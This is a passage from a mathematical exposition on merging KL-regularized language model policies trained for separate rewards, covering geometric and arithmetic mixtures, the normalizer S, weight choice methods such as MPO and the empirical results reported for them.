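E_π[r] − β Σ α_i KL(π‖π_ref,i),

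where the α_i lie strictly between zero and one and sum to one. They first reduce the several penalties to one. Since the α_i sum to one, the terms in log π add up to a single log π, and

Σ α_i KL(π‖π_ref,i) = KL(π‖q) − log F.

Here q is the geometric mixture of the reference models with exponents α_i, and F is its total before normalization. Because log F does not depend on π, this is the ordinary KL-regularized problem with q as the reference model, and the optimum is proportional to q exp(r/β).

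Aminian and colleagues have in mind a single reward that applies to all the reference models. A weighted sum is also a single reward, so we can set r = Σ w_i r_i and α_i = w_i, for positive weights that sum to one. The optimum is then proportional to

∏ π_ref,i^(w_i) exp(w_i r_i/β) = ∏ [π_ref,i exp(r_i/β)]^(w_i),

and each bracket is π_i times a constant. The plain mixture ∏ π_i^(w_i), once normalized, therefore maximizes

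E_π[Σ w_i r_i] − β Σ w_i KL(π‖π_ref,i).

This is the weighted sum of the separate models' training objectives, each with its own reward and penalty. If all the reference models are the same, the penalties merge into one, and we recover the original theorem for W = 1.

In the example, the mixture of the two reference models is (0.504, 0.291, 0.206), and tilting it by the equally weighted rewards gives exactly the plain mixture found above. The averaged penalty cannot be zero, because no policy equals both reference models. Its lowest value is −log F, or 0.028 nats here.

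According to Aminian and colleagues, Le and colleagues posed the several-reference problem for language models in 2024 but found an exact closed-form solution hard to derive, so they optimized a lower bound. The solution to that lower bound uses a weighted harmonic mean of the reference models instead of a geometric one. In the example, it gives (0.474, 0.263, 0.263), which is close to but not equal to the exact answer.

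Averaging the penalties is reasonable if the reference models are all good general-purpose models, but it is harder to defend if one of them is much weaker. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which cannot all have started from the same network. One of their weightings puts 0.75 on the coding model. The exact whole-response version of this mixture solves a problem in which three quarters of the penalty pulls toward the model that the coding model started from.

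Reference models may also have different supports. Aminian and colleagues point out that the mixture gives probability zero to any response that one of the models excludes, even if the others allow it. This cannot happen with a single reference model and finite rewards.

### Whole responses

The theorem applies to whole responses because each reward scores a complete response and the KL divergence compares distributions over complete responses. Liu and colleagues mix next-token probabilities only as an approximation, because computing S(x) would require an infeasible sum over all possible responses.

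Like Z(x), S(x) cancels from any comparison of two responses. Shi and colleagues use this cancellation to search for the most probable response under the mixture. They prove that this response has the highest probability under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold.

The threshold in the proof is the weighted reward of the most probable response, so a user cannot set it in advance. In the running example with equal weights, A and B tie as the most probable responses, each with a weighted reward of 1.099. C has the highest weighted reward, 1.386, but is less probable because the reference model makes it half as likely as A or B. Finding the response with the highest weighted reward would require lowering β or searching for it another way.

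### What a weight means

A policy depends on its reward only through r_i/β, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of its reward. If we double every value of r_1 and train again at β = 1, the helpfulness policy becomes (0.9, 0.011, 0.089), and its equal mixture with π_2 becomes (0.5625, 0.1875, 0.25) instead of (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The new mixture is also the optimum for weights of 1 and 1/2 on the original rewards. The ranking of responses by helpfulness and the nominal weights are unchanged, but the mixture now makes the thorough answer three times as likely as the terse one.

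Subtracting a constant from each reward does not solve this. Wang and colleagues subtract β log Z_i(x) and describe this as projecting the rewards onto a shared scale, but it only shifts them. A doubled reward still has twice the spread after the shift. For fixed weights, the shift does not change the optimal policy.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes the units, and Wang and colleagues list earlier work that does this before training. One can also make the correction after training, using only the models. For a given prompt, β log(π_i/π_ref) differs from r_i by a constant, so the two have the same standard deviation over responses from the reference model. In the example with the doubled reward, the standard deviation of r_1 is 1.98 and that of r_2 is 0.99. Halving the exponent on the helpfulness policy to 1/4 and giving the remaining 1/4 to the reference model restores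 (0.375, 0.375, 0.25).

This correction requires choosing between a separate standard deviation for each prompt and one for all prompts. On a harmless question, nearly all of the reference model's answers are safe, so a safety reward hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation for that prompt would magnify any noise in the reward. A single standard deviation would avoid this, but the recovered rewards contain an unknown constant for each prompt, so it would have to be calculated by pooling the variation within prompts and excluding the differences between them.

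## The mixture as the policy closest to all the others, and how it differs from other averages

When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the geometric mixture is also the policy with the smallest weighted average KL divergence to the single-objective policies. This description doesn't involve rewards or a reference model.

### The closest-policy identity

By the loss identity, the score of any policy π on objective i alone is

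E_π[r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i).

Multiply each of these equations by its weight and add them. Because the weights sum to one, the K weighted penalties on the left add up to exactly one penalty, and the sum is the objective for the weighted reward:

E_π[Σ w_i r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β Σ w_i log Z_i − β Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, so maximizing the weighted reward under the penalty is the same problem as minimizing Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i).

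To solve the second problem, apply the identity with which Aminian and colleagues merge several reference models into one, now with the trained policies in their place:

Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖π_w) − log S.

The divergence on the right is zero only at π = π_w, so the mixture is the unique minimizer.

The rewards and the reference model drop out because the single-objective policies already account for them. Each π_i is the best trade-off between increasing r_i and staying close to the reference model, and a policy's divergence from π_i measures how much worse it does than π_i on that objective. Minimizing the average loss therefore requires only the π_i. If the weights did not sum to one, the left side would have W penalties instead of one, and the reference model would no longer drop out.

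In the running example with equal weights, the mixture (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) has a divergence of 0.405 from each of the two policies. Subtracting this from log 4.8 = 1.569 gives the optimal score of 1.163 again, apart from rounding.

Statisticians call the geometric mixture a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to combine several experts' forecasts. The review *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) states the minimizing property as a theorem, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits it to a 2009 paper by Abbas. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for next-token distributions in which the weights may vary from token to token.

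In that literature the choice of average is open. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) pairs KL divergence with the geometric mean and squared Euclidean distance with the arithmetic mean, and suggests that philosophers could argue from a choice of divergence to a choice of average, or the reverse. For the policies considered here, the average must be geometric, because the training penalty is a KL divergence with the trained policy as its first argument.

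### The arithmetic mixture

The arithmetic mixture Σ w_i π_i minimizes the weighted sum of divergences in the other direction, Σ w_i KL(π_i‖π). Aminian and colleagues prove the corresponding identity, that this sum equals KL(Σ w_i π_i‖π) plus a constant, the entropy of the mixture minus the weighted average entropy of the policies.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for responses with very low probabilities. Like the training penalty, KL(π‖π_i) keeps π away from responses that π_i makes very unlikely. KL(π_i‖π) is large when π gives very little probability to responses that π_i makes likely, so minimizing it across the models forces π to cover all of their likely responses. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the first direction "zero-forcing" and the second "zero-avoiding".

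Both averages belong to a larger family, which Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. Each member of the family raises the probabilities to a power τ, takes their weighted arithmetic mean, raises the result to 1/τ and normalizes. This gives the arithmetic mixture at τ = 1 and approaches the geometric mixture as τ goes to zero. As τ goes to −∞ or +∞, it approaches the normalized minimum or maximum of the probabilities. For each finite τ, the result minimizes a weighted sum of divergences whose type depends on τ.

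The next table shows the results for four members of the family on the running example with equal weights. The loss is how far each score falls below the optimal score of 1.163.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average KL to π_1 and π_2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.549 | 0.144 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.426 | 0.020 |
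| Maximum | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.478 | 0.072 |
| π_ref | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.412 | 0.007 |
| π_1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.732 | 0.327 |

The arithmetic mixture loses 0.020, while the reference model loses only 0.007. Averaging two well-trained policies can thus be worse than not training. Training raised the probability of A in one policy and B in the other, and slightly lowered the probability of C in both. Averaging the policies nearly cancels the opposite shifts between A and B but keeps the drop in C. As a result, the mixture's average weighted reward is 1.147, below the reference model's 1.156, and it still incurs a small KL penalty.

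This ordering depends on the weights. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the optimum is far from the reference model, which loses 0.117, while the arithmetic mixture loses 0.015.

Sampling from the arithmetic mixture amounts to picking one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting that model write the whole response. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a random dictatorship. For any reward, the arithmetic mixture's average is the weighted average of the models' averages, so it can never exceed that of the best single model. In the example, π_1, π_2 and their arithmetic mixture all have the same average weighted reward. The arithmetic mixture scores higher, 1.143 against 0.836, only because it is closer to the reference model.

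Chan and colleagues make the same argument about accuracy and then test it. They combined pairs of prompts for one model, and pairs of models, on tasks that included database queries, school-level math problems and sorting words. The product and the minimum generally beat averaging, and the minimum did best overall. Combining also often beat the better of the two components, though not on multiple-choice questions. These tasks have checkable answers, so two models that agree are more likely to be right. The experiments support seeking agreement on such tasks, but they don't test the KL-optimal policy for a sum of rewards.

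Averaging next-token probabilities is different again, because no single model writes the whole response. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) points out that a token drawn from the average may be one that only a single model favors. All the models then have to continue from text that most of them would rarely have produced.

### Adding exponentiated rewards

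The arithmetic mixture is also optimal for a reward, but not for a weighted sum. The relevant result comes from Todorov's work on control in 2009, which van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) extend in *Will it Blend?*. Todorov combined tasks by adding the exponentials of their rewards. In the notation used here, the combined reward is

r_or = β log Σ w_i exp(r_i/β),

a smooth version of the maximum. Tilting the reference model by it gives

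π_ref Σ w_i exp(r_i/β) = Σ w_i Z_i π_i,

so the optimum is an arithmetic mixture with weights proportional to w_i Z_i.

In the running example the two partition functions are equal, so the optimum for equal weights is the arithmetic mixture in the table. The combined reward is log 5 = 1.609 for A and B and log 4 = 1.386 for C. This ranks C last, whereas the sum of rewards ranks it first. Response A is excellent on helpfulness and B on brevity, which is enough when success at either task counts in full, while C is only fairly good at both.

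This optimum depends on the partition functions, so it cannot be found from the trained policies alone. For example, adding 10 to every value of r_1 multiplies Z_1 by about 22,000, and the optimum becomes almost exactly π_1.

Van Niekerk and colleagues prove their result for tasks with many steps, provided that each action has a fixed outcome and the tasks differ only in the reward at the end. Text generation with a reward for the finished response meets both conditions. They also show that as the penalty coefficient falls to zero, the composed value approaches the largest of the separate values, regardless of the weights.

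### Adding soft Q-functions

In control theory, the counterpart of the geometric mixture combines tasks with "and", meaning that the policy should do all of them at once. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for the policy's randomness to the reward. This is the special case of KL-regularized reinforcement learning in which the reference model is uniform.

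Haarnoja and colleagues train a *soft Q-function*, Q, for each task. It gives the expected future reward, including entropy bonuses, of taking an action now and acting optimally for that task afterwards. The optimal policy for the task chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the coefficient on the entropy bonus. Averaging the Q-functions of several tasks therefore multiplies powers of their policies, which gives a geometric mixture at every step.

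This is exact for a single decision but only approximate over many steps, where the averaged Q-function can be too high but never too low. Each Q-function is calculated as if the robot will pursue one task alone from the next step on, which it cannot do for both tasks.

The running example shows the error if we split the responses into tokens. Suppose that A and B begin with the same token and C with a different one, and that we use the actual reference model instead of a uniform one. After the first token of A and B, the helpfulness policy can still favor A and the brevity policy can still favor B, so this position is worth log 5 = 1.609 to each. It is worth only log 3 = 1.099 to a policy for the averaged reward, because A and B have the same middling averaged reward. The position after C's first token is worth 1.386 on either calculation.

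Averaging the values thus makes the shared token look better than C's token, when it is worse. The resulting policy is (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) instead of (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). In this example, mixing geometrically at every token happens to give the same policy as the arithmetic mixture of whole responses, so it has the same loss of 0.020. The geometric mixture of whole responses avoids the error because each response is treated as one action, with no later steps.

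Haarnoja and colleagues bound the error by how much the two policies diverge at later steps, so the bound is small if the policies agree there. The bound is infinite for two different deterministic policies, and the researchers conclude that such policies are poorly suited to composition. But they say the bound is probably quite loose, and in their simulated tests, policies trained without the entropy bonus often combined reasonably well too.

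### Averaging parameters

All the combinations so far act on probabilities or values. Rewarded soups instead averages the parameters of models that started from the same network. It sets each parameter to Σ w_i θ_i, where θ_i is the parameter's value in model i. The result is a single network, so generating text takes no more compute or memory than with one model, whereas a geometric mixture requires keeping all the models in memory.

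The method assumes that, for any weighted sum of the rewards, some weighted average of the separately trained parameters is optimal. Shi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail under the KL penalty. Their counterexample has three responses, three rewards, a uniform reference model and β = 1. Reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others.

Network i has two layers. The first layer has three units, of which only unit i is active, with weight 1. The second connects unit i to response i, again with weight 1. The network's outputs, from which softmax computes the probabilities, are then 1 for response i and 0 for the others, which is exactly the optimal policy for reward i. Now average the three networks with coefficients λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3. Both layers shrink by these factors, so output i is the product of two small numbers:

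(λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²).

For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal outputs are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus the same constant t for all three. An average of the three networks would need coefficients of √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3) to produce these outputs. These coefficients add up to at least 1.39 or so, the sum at t = 0. The coefficients of an average must add up to 1, so no average of the networks is optimal. Averaging the networks' outputs does give the optimal result.

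The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and in this example it is small, about 0.005. Using the reward weights as coefficients gives the probabilities (0.272, 0.304, 0.424), while the optimum is (0.230, 0.321, 0.448). The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that parameter averaging works badly in practice.

The two methods agree when the models differ only in a final linear layer. Averaging that layer's parameters averages the logits, and because softmax exponentiates the logits, this is equivalent to multiplying powers of the next-token probabilities and renormalizing. The same reasoning suggests that the methods should stay close when training changes the parameters so little that the logits respond almost linearly.

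Another example from Shi and colleagues shows that the result of parameter averaging depends on more than the policies being averaged. An attention layer uses two matrices only through their product, so reversing the signs of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But averaging a matrix equally with its negative gives zero. When they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two small models, the averaged network became noticeably worse. The reversal doesn't affect any method that combines probabilities. Fine-tuning from a common start is unlikely to produce such a reversal by itself, so the example applies mainly to models with different training histories.

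### The veto property

A response that one model makes very unlikely stays unlikely in the geometric mixture, even if all the other models favor it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives an example in which the equal geometric mixture of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.03, 0.97). The arithmetic mean is about (0.25, 0.75). One model can also make a response nearly certain in the mixture by making every alternative unlikely, as the first model does here for the second response.

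The strength of the veto depends on the weight, so a safety model with a small weight has a weak veto. Before normalization, a probability of one in a million multiplies a response's total by 0.001 if the model's weight is one half, but by 0.25 if its weight is 0.1.

The range of the reward also limits how far a policy can shift the odds between responses. If a safety reward runs from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the exact safety policy can lower the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most exp(10), or about 22,000, compared with the reference model. In a mixture that gives this policy a weight of one half, its contribution is at most the square root of that factor, about 148.

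A veto is useful when every objective has to be met. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack toy bricks with a robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle, then combined them. In ten trials with the obstacle present, the avoidance policy never stacked the bricks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the bricks in 30% of the trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the bricks in all ten. An arithmetic mixture of whole attempts would have run one of the two original policies each time, and neither could do both tasks. Safety also calls for a veto, because being helpful does not make a dangerous answer acceptable.

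It also helps find what two descriptions have in common. Chan and colleagues asked the small model GPT-2 to complete "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities of the complete answers. James Baldwin is a likely author but an unlikely physicist, so the product gives that name a low probability. Carl Sagan is relatively likely under both prompts. Over 200 completions, the product had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities under a single prompt asking for a physicist and author. Multiplying token by token reduced the correlation to 0.09, because it favored bland openings such as "a great guy".

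Mutual vetoes can even benefit every model, by a measure that Lee and colleagues propose. They define a model's utility for a response as the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and ask whether every model's average utility is higher under the combined policy than under its own. They prove that an arithmetic mixture can never raise this average for one model without lowering it for another. A geometric mixture can raise it for all of them if there are at least three possible responses.

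For instance, the policies (0.2, 0.001, 0.799) and (0.001, 0.2, 0.799) each give almost no probability to the other's second most likely response, so their equal geometric mixture gives the third response probability 0.966. This raises the average utility from −0.508 to −0.362 for both, whereas the arithmetic mixture lowers it to −1.035. But average utility is higher for policies that concentrate on a model's most likely responses, and the improvement is not guaranteed: in the running example, the geometric mixture lowers average utility for both models, from −0.721 to −1.488.

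The veto does harm when a low probability does not mean a response is bad. Dekoninck and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined writing styles. A token that is very rare in one style stays rare in the combination unless the other style has a very large weight, so unusual traits tend to disappear. They added a "union" operator that takes the larger of the two probabilities for each token. When they asked a model what a UFO is, the geometric combination of a human and an alien persona gave a chatty but ordinary human answer. With the union, the speaker greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned its own fellow beings.

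For models trained on rewards, the more serious problem is that one model can wrongly make a response very unlikely under the mixture. An exact single-objective policy makes a response much less likely than the reference model does only if the response's reward is comparatively low. A trained model may also do this because training collapsed onto a few answers, and the low probability affects the mixture in the same way in both cases.

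Suppose that training for brevity produced (0.1, 0.899, 0.001) instead of the exact (0.083, 0.750, 0.167), nearly eliminating C even though it has a good brevity reward. The equal geometric mixture with π_1 then gives C a probability of 0.023, compared with 0.25 at the optimum, and loses 0.203 on the objective. With exact policies the geometric mixture is always at least as good as the arithmetic mixture, but with this one flawed model the arithmetic mixture gives C 0.084 and loses 0.094, less than half as much.

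## The normalizing constant and what it measures

When the weights sum to one, the mixture normalizer is

S(x) = Σ_y ∏_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i).

In the running example with equal weights, S is 2/3. S measures how much the single-objective policies disagree, and −β log S is the loss, in units of reward, from using one policy for all the objectives.

### The formula and its upper bound

To express S through the partition functions, replace each π_i by π_ref exp(r_i/β)/Z_i. The weights sum to one, so the powers of the reference model multiply to π_ref. The exponentials multiply to exp(r_w/β), where r_w is the weighted sum of the rewards. Summing over responses gives S = Z_w / ∏ Z_i^(w_i), or

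log S = log Z_w − Σ w_i log Z_i.

In the example this is 3.2/4.8 = 2/3 again. Adding a constant to one of the rewards changes the partition functions but not S, because S depends only on the policies.

For non-negative weights, S is at most one. Hölder's inequality says that for non-negative numbers a_i(y) and non-negative weights that sum to one,

Σ_y ∏ a_i(y)^(w_i) ≤ ∏ [Σ_y a_i(y)]^(w_i).

If a_i is the policy π_i, every sum on the right is 1, so S ≤ 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses the same inequality to bound the normalizer of a mixture of reference models.

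For each response y, the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities π_i(y) is at most their weighted arithmetic mean Σ w_i π_i(y), and the two are equal only if all the probabilities with positive weight are equal. The arithmetic means sum to one over all responses, so S is one only if the policies with positive weight are identical. With a negative weight, S can be greater than one.

### The price of a shared policy

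The best attainable score on reward r_i alone is β log Z_i, and the best attainable score on the weighted sum is β log Z_w. Multiplying the formula for log S by −β gives

−β log S = Σ w_i β log Z_i − β log Z_w.

Suppose, as in the running example, that half the users of a service want helpful answers and half want brief ones. If the service can tell the two groups apart, it can give each its own policy, for an average score of 1.569. If everyone has to use the same policy, the best possible average is 1.163. The difference is 0.405, or −log(2/3).

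The average reward falls by 0.708, from 1.879 to 1.171. But the shared policy is very close to the reference model, so the KL penalty also falls, by 0.303, which leaves a net loss of 0.405. By the closest-policy identity, this loss equals β times the average divergence from the mixture to the two single-objective policies.

The loss from using one shared policy instead of two separate ones depends on β as well as on the rewards. At β = 2 it is 0.227, because both separate policies stay close to the reference model and hence to each other. At β = 0.5 it is 0.621. As β approaches zero, one separate policy always answers A, the other always answers B, and the shared policy always answers C, so the loss approaches 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811.

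The loss from combining the rewards also varies between prompts. If the most helpful answer to a question is a single word, training for helpfulness and training for brevity favor the same answer, and S(x) is close to one. The loss for a set of prompts is the average of −β log S(x) over those prompts.

When the policies are exact, all the disagreement between them comes from the rewards. Trained models can also differ by accident, for instance because they saw their training data in a different order. Two models trained on the same reward would then have S below one, even though their objectives do not conflict.

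### Two policies

For two policies with weights w and 1 − w, S is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order w,

D_w(π_1‖π_2) = log[Σ_y π_1(y)^w π_2(y)^(1−w)] / (w − 1).

The sum in brackets is S, so −log S = (1 − w) D_w(π_1‖π_2). *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to measure how compatible two policies are. As w approaches one, the Rényi divergence approaches KL(π_1‖π_2), which is 1.465 in the example. Moving the first 1% of the weight from helpfulness to brevity therefore raises −log S from zero to about 0.015.

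The largest value of −log S over all w between zero and one is called the Chernoff information, C. It determines how quickly one can tell which of the two policies is writing the responses. With n independent responses to the same prompt, the error probability of the best test falls roughly as exp(−nC). In the example, C is 0.405 by symmetry, so each additional response cuts the error probability by about a third. When two policies are easy to tell apart in this sense, any policy that combines them has a large KL divergence from at least one of them.

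### How expected rewards change with the weights

Let V(w) = β log Z_w be the best attainable score as a function of the weights, which need not sum to one here. Write E_w for an average under π_w. Differentiating Z_w = Σ_y π_ref exp(Σ w_i r_i/β) gives

∂V/∂w_i = Σ_y π_ref exp(r_w/β) r_i / Z_w = E_w[r_i].

The derivative of the best score with respect to a weight is the expected value, under the optimal policy, of the reward it multiplies. The optimal policy also changes with the weight, but this has no first-order effect on the score because the policy already maximizes it.

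For the curvature, differentiate log π_w(y) with respect to w_j. The result is (r_j(y) − E_w[r_j])/β, and therefore

∂²V/∂w_i∂w_j = ∂E_w[r_i]/∂w_j = Cov_w(r_i, r_j)/β.

When i = j, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so raising one weight while holding the others and β fixed never lowers the expected value of its reward. The expected value of any other reward rises if that reward correlates positively with the first under the current policy, and falls if it correlates negatively.

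In the example with equal weights, the variance of r_1 is 0.921 and its covariance with r_2 is −0.890. Raising w_1 from 0.5 to 0.6 should raise expected helpfulness by about 0.092 and lower expected brevity by about 0.089. The exact changes are 0.091 and 0.088. The variance also explains diminishing returns. Once a policy gives almost only safe answers, the safety reward hardly varies, so raising its weight further has little effect.

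*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives such results from the fact that log Z is a cumulant-generating function, whose first derivatives are means and whose second derivatives are covariances. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the problem of maximizing a helpfulness reward r subject to a limit on the average of a cost c that measures harm. This leads to the combined reward r − λc, where λ is the weight on −c.

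The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the λ at which this cost equals the limit. The search needs only a small set of prompts and some responses to each from the reference model. The limit applies to the average over prompts and responses, so a single response can still be very harmful.

The guarantee about raising a weight is weaker if the weights must sum to one, because raising one then lowers another. The next table shows the effect in the running example.

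| Weight on r_1 | Average r_1 | Average r_2 | S | −β log S | KL to π_1 | KL to π_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 1.879 | 1 | 0 | 1.465 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.737 | 1.589 | 0.744 | 0.296 | 0.935 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1.171 | 1.171 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 1.589 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.296 | 0.083 | 0.935 |
| 1 | 1.879 | 0.414 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.465 |

Here the expected value of each reward rises with its own weight, but this doesn't always happen. When weight moves from r_2 to r_1, the expected value of r_1 changes at the rate [Var(r_1) − Cov(r_1, r_2)]/β, which can be negative. For example, if r_2 = 2r_1, the expected value of r_1 is 2.101 with all the weight on r_2 but only 1.879 with all the weight on r_1, because the total reward is then smaller relative to the KL penalty.

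As weight moves toward π_1, E_w[r_1] can fall, but the difference E_w[r_1] − E_w[r_2] cannot, since it changes at the rate Var(r_1 − r_2)/β, which is never negative. The score on r_1 including its KL penalty cannot fall either, because the mixture gets closer to π_1.

The curvature also determines the loss from using slightly wrong weights. This loss is about half the squared error in either weight times the variance of r_1 − r_2, divided by β, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. If the right weights are 0.55 and 0.45 and a developer uses 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.0025 × 3.62/2, or 0.0045.

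### Choosing weights by minimizing log S

Wang and colleagues use S to choose the weights when nobody has specified them. Their max-min method, MPO, subtracts β log Z_i from each reward. The normalized reward is then β log(π_i/π_ref), and subtracting the KL penalty gives objective i the score −β KL(π‖π_i). MPO therefore minimizes the policy's largest average divergence from any of the single-objective policies.

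As the earlier minimax argument showed, the weights of this policy minimize the average of log S(x) over prompts. Since −β log S is the price of sharing a policy, these are the weights at which sharing is most expensive. The slope of log S in w_i is

E_w[log π_i] = E_w[log π_w] − KL(π_w‖π_i).

The first term on the right is the same for every i, so moving weight from a policy close to the mixture to one farther away lowers log S. At the minimum, all policies with positive weight have the same average divergence from the mixture, and policies with zero weight are no farther away. In the table, S is lowest at equal weights, where both divergences are 0.405.

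MPO finds the weights by gradient steps. Each step takes one prompt, samples 40 responses to it from the reference model, and estimates the slopes. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The final weights are the averages over all steps. This requires only the probabilities that the trained models assign to the sampled responses, so it needs no reinforcement learning or reward model.

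The responses are sampled from the reference model, so each product ∏ π_i^(w_i) has to be divided by π_ref before averaging. The convergence proof includes this division, but the algorithm as printed omits it and would therefore give the slopes of a different sum.

Forty samples may also be too few. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for this kind of estimate grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the sampling distribution to the target. By that rule, 40 responses are enough only if the mixture is within about 3.7 nats (log 40) of the reference model.

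### How MPO performed

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.1 to train two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 to complete movie reviews, one on comparisons that favored positive sentiment and the other on comparisons that favored short reviews. The weight on the sentiment model settled at 0.386, leaving 0.614 for the conciseness model. The conciseness model got more weight because the equal-weight mixture was farther from it than from the sentiment model, not because conciseness is more important. The chosen weights gave a better worst-case score than six evenly spaced weightings, as the theory predicts.

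A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with equally weighted rewarded soups and with MaxMin-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximize the lowest reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the reference model's, separately for each objective. The win rates are percentages and exclude ties.

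| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | Rewarded soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |

MPO has the highest minimum at both values of β. At β = 0.1, however, it leads rewarded soups by only 1.5 points, is well behind on harmlessness, and loses to the untrained reference model on helpfulness more often than it wins. The results at β = 0.5 are more convincing because MPO beats the reference model on all three objectives and is only 0.6 points behind rewarded soups on harmlessness.

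The win rates have no error bars. With 1,000 untied comparisons, each would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the lead at β = 0.1 could easily be due to chance. MPO also chose its weights while rewarded soups used equal ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of mixing probabilities instead of parameters.

At β = 0.1, the weight on the humor model fell to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmless model already scored well on the humor reward. Yet when the GPT judges compared each model's humor with the reference model's, they preferred the harmless model in only 46.3% of untied comparisons and the helpful model in 39.1%. Surprisingly, a mixture of mainly these two reached 54.1%. A mixture can be better than its components, as response C shows in the running example, but noisy judgments could also explain the result.

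At β = 0.5, when Wang and colleagues left out any one of the three models and chose new weights, the corresponding reward fell below the reference model's average. Without the humor model, for example, the humor reward dropped from 0.19 standard deviations above that average to 0.10 below it.

### Worst-case weights for the raw rewards

MPO's guarantee applies to normalized rewards, so it may not protect the objective with the lowest raw reward. Suppose every value of r_2 in the running example is one point lower. The policies and S don't change, and MPO still gives the objectives equal weights. The average rewards are 1.17 for helpfulness and 0.17 for brevity. Maximizing the lower of the two raw averages, minus the KL penalty, would put a weight of 0.8 on brevity and give both rewards an average of about 0.66. If zero is the lowest acceptable level for both rewards, the second choice keeps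 the lower average much further above it.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw rewards. Its method trains a value function for each objective to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. At each step, it finds the weights that minimize log Z for the next block of text, with the predicted values in place of the rewards. This leaves out the term −Σ w_i log Z_i that MPO includes through S, so the slopes are expected values instead of divergences. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have a higher one.

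This requires rewards on comparable scales. For a test with five objectives, Son and colleagues standardized the rewards first. The weights also change during a response, whereas MPO uses one set for all prompts.

In the main experiments, the method draws 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens from the reference model, computes the worst-case weights and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. This only approximates the optimal policy, which would sample blocks with the right probabilities. The printed update for the weights also multiplies each candidate by its reference probability, which counts that probability twice because the candidates are already drawn from the reference model.

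Son and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with fixed equal weights and 54.6% for a model trained on the equally weighted rewards. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so this test gives little evidence that the worst-case weights help.

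The method beat the other decoding methods by up to 20% when reward models did the scoring, but the value functions had been trained to predict those same rewards. It also outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, though the worst-case reward of both fell as the number of objectives grew. Computing the weights adds less than 4.5% to the time of block-by-block decoding, which is about ten times slower than ordinary generation.

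### Normalizing at each token

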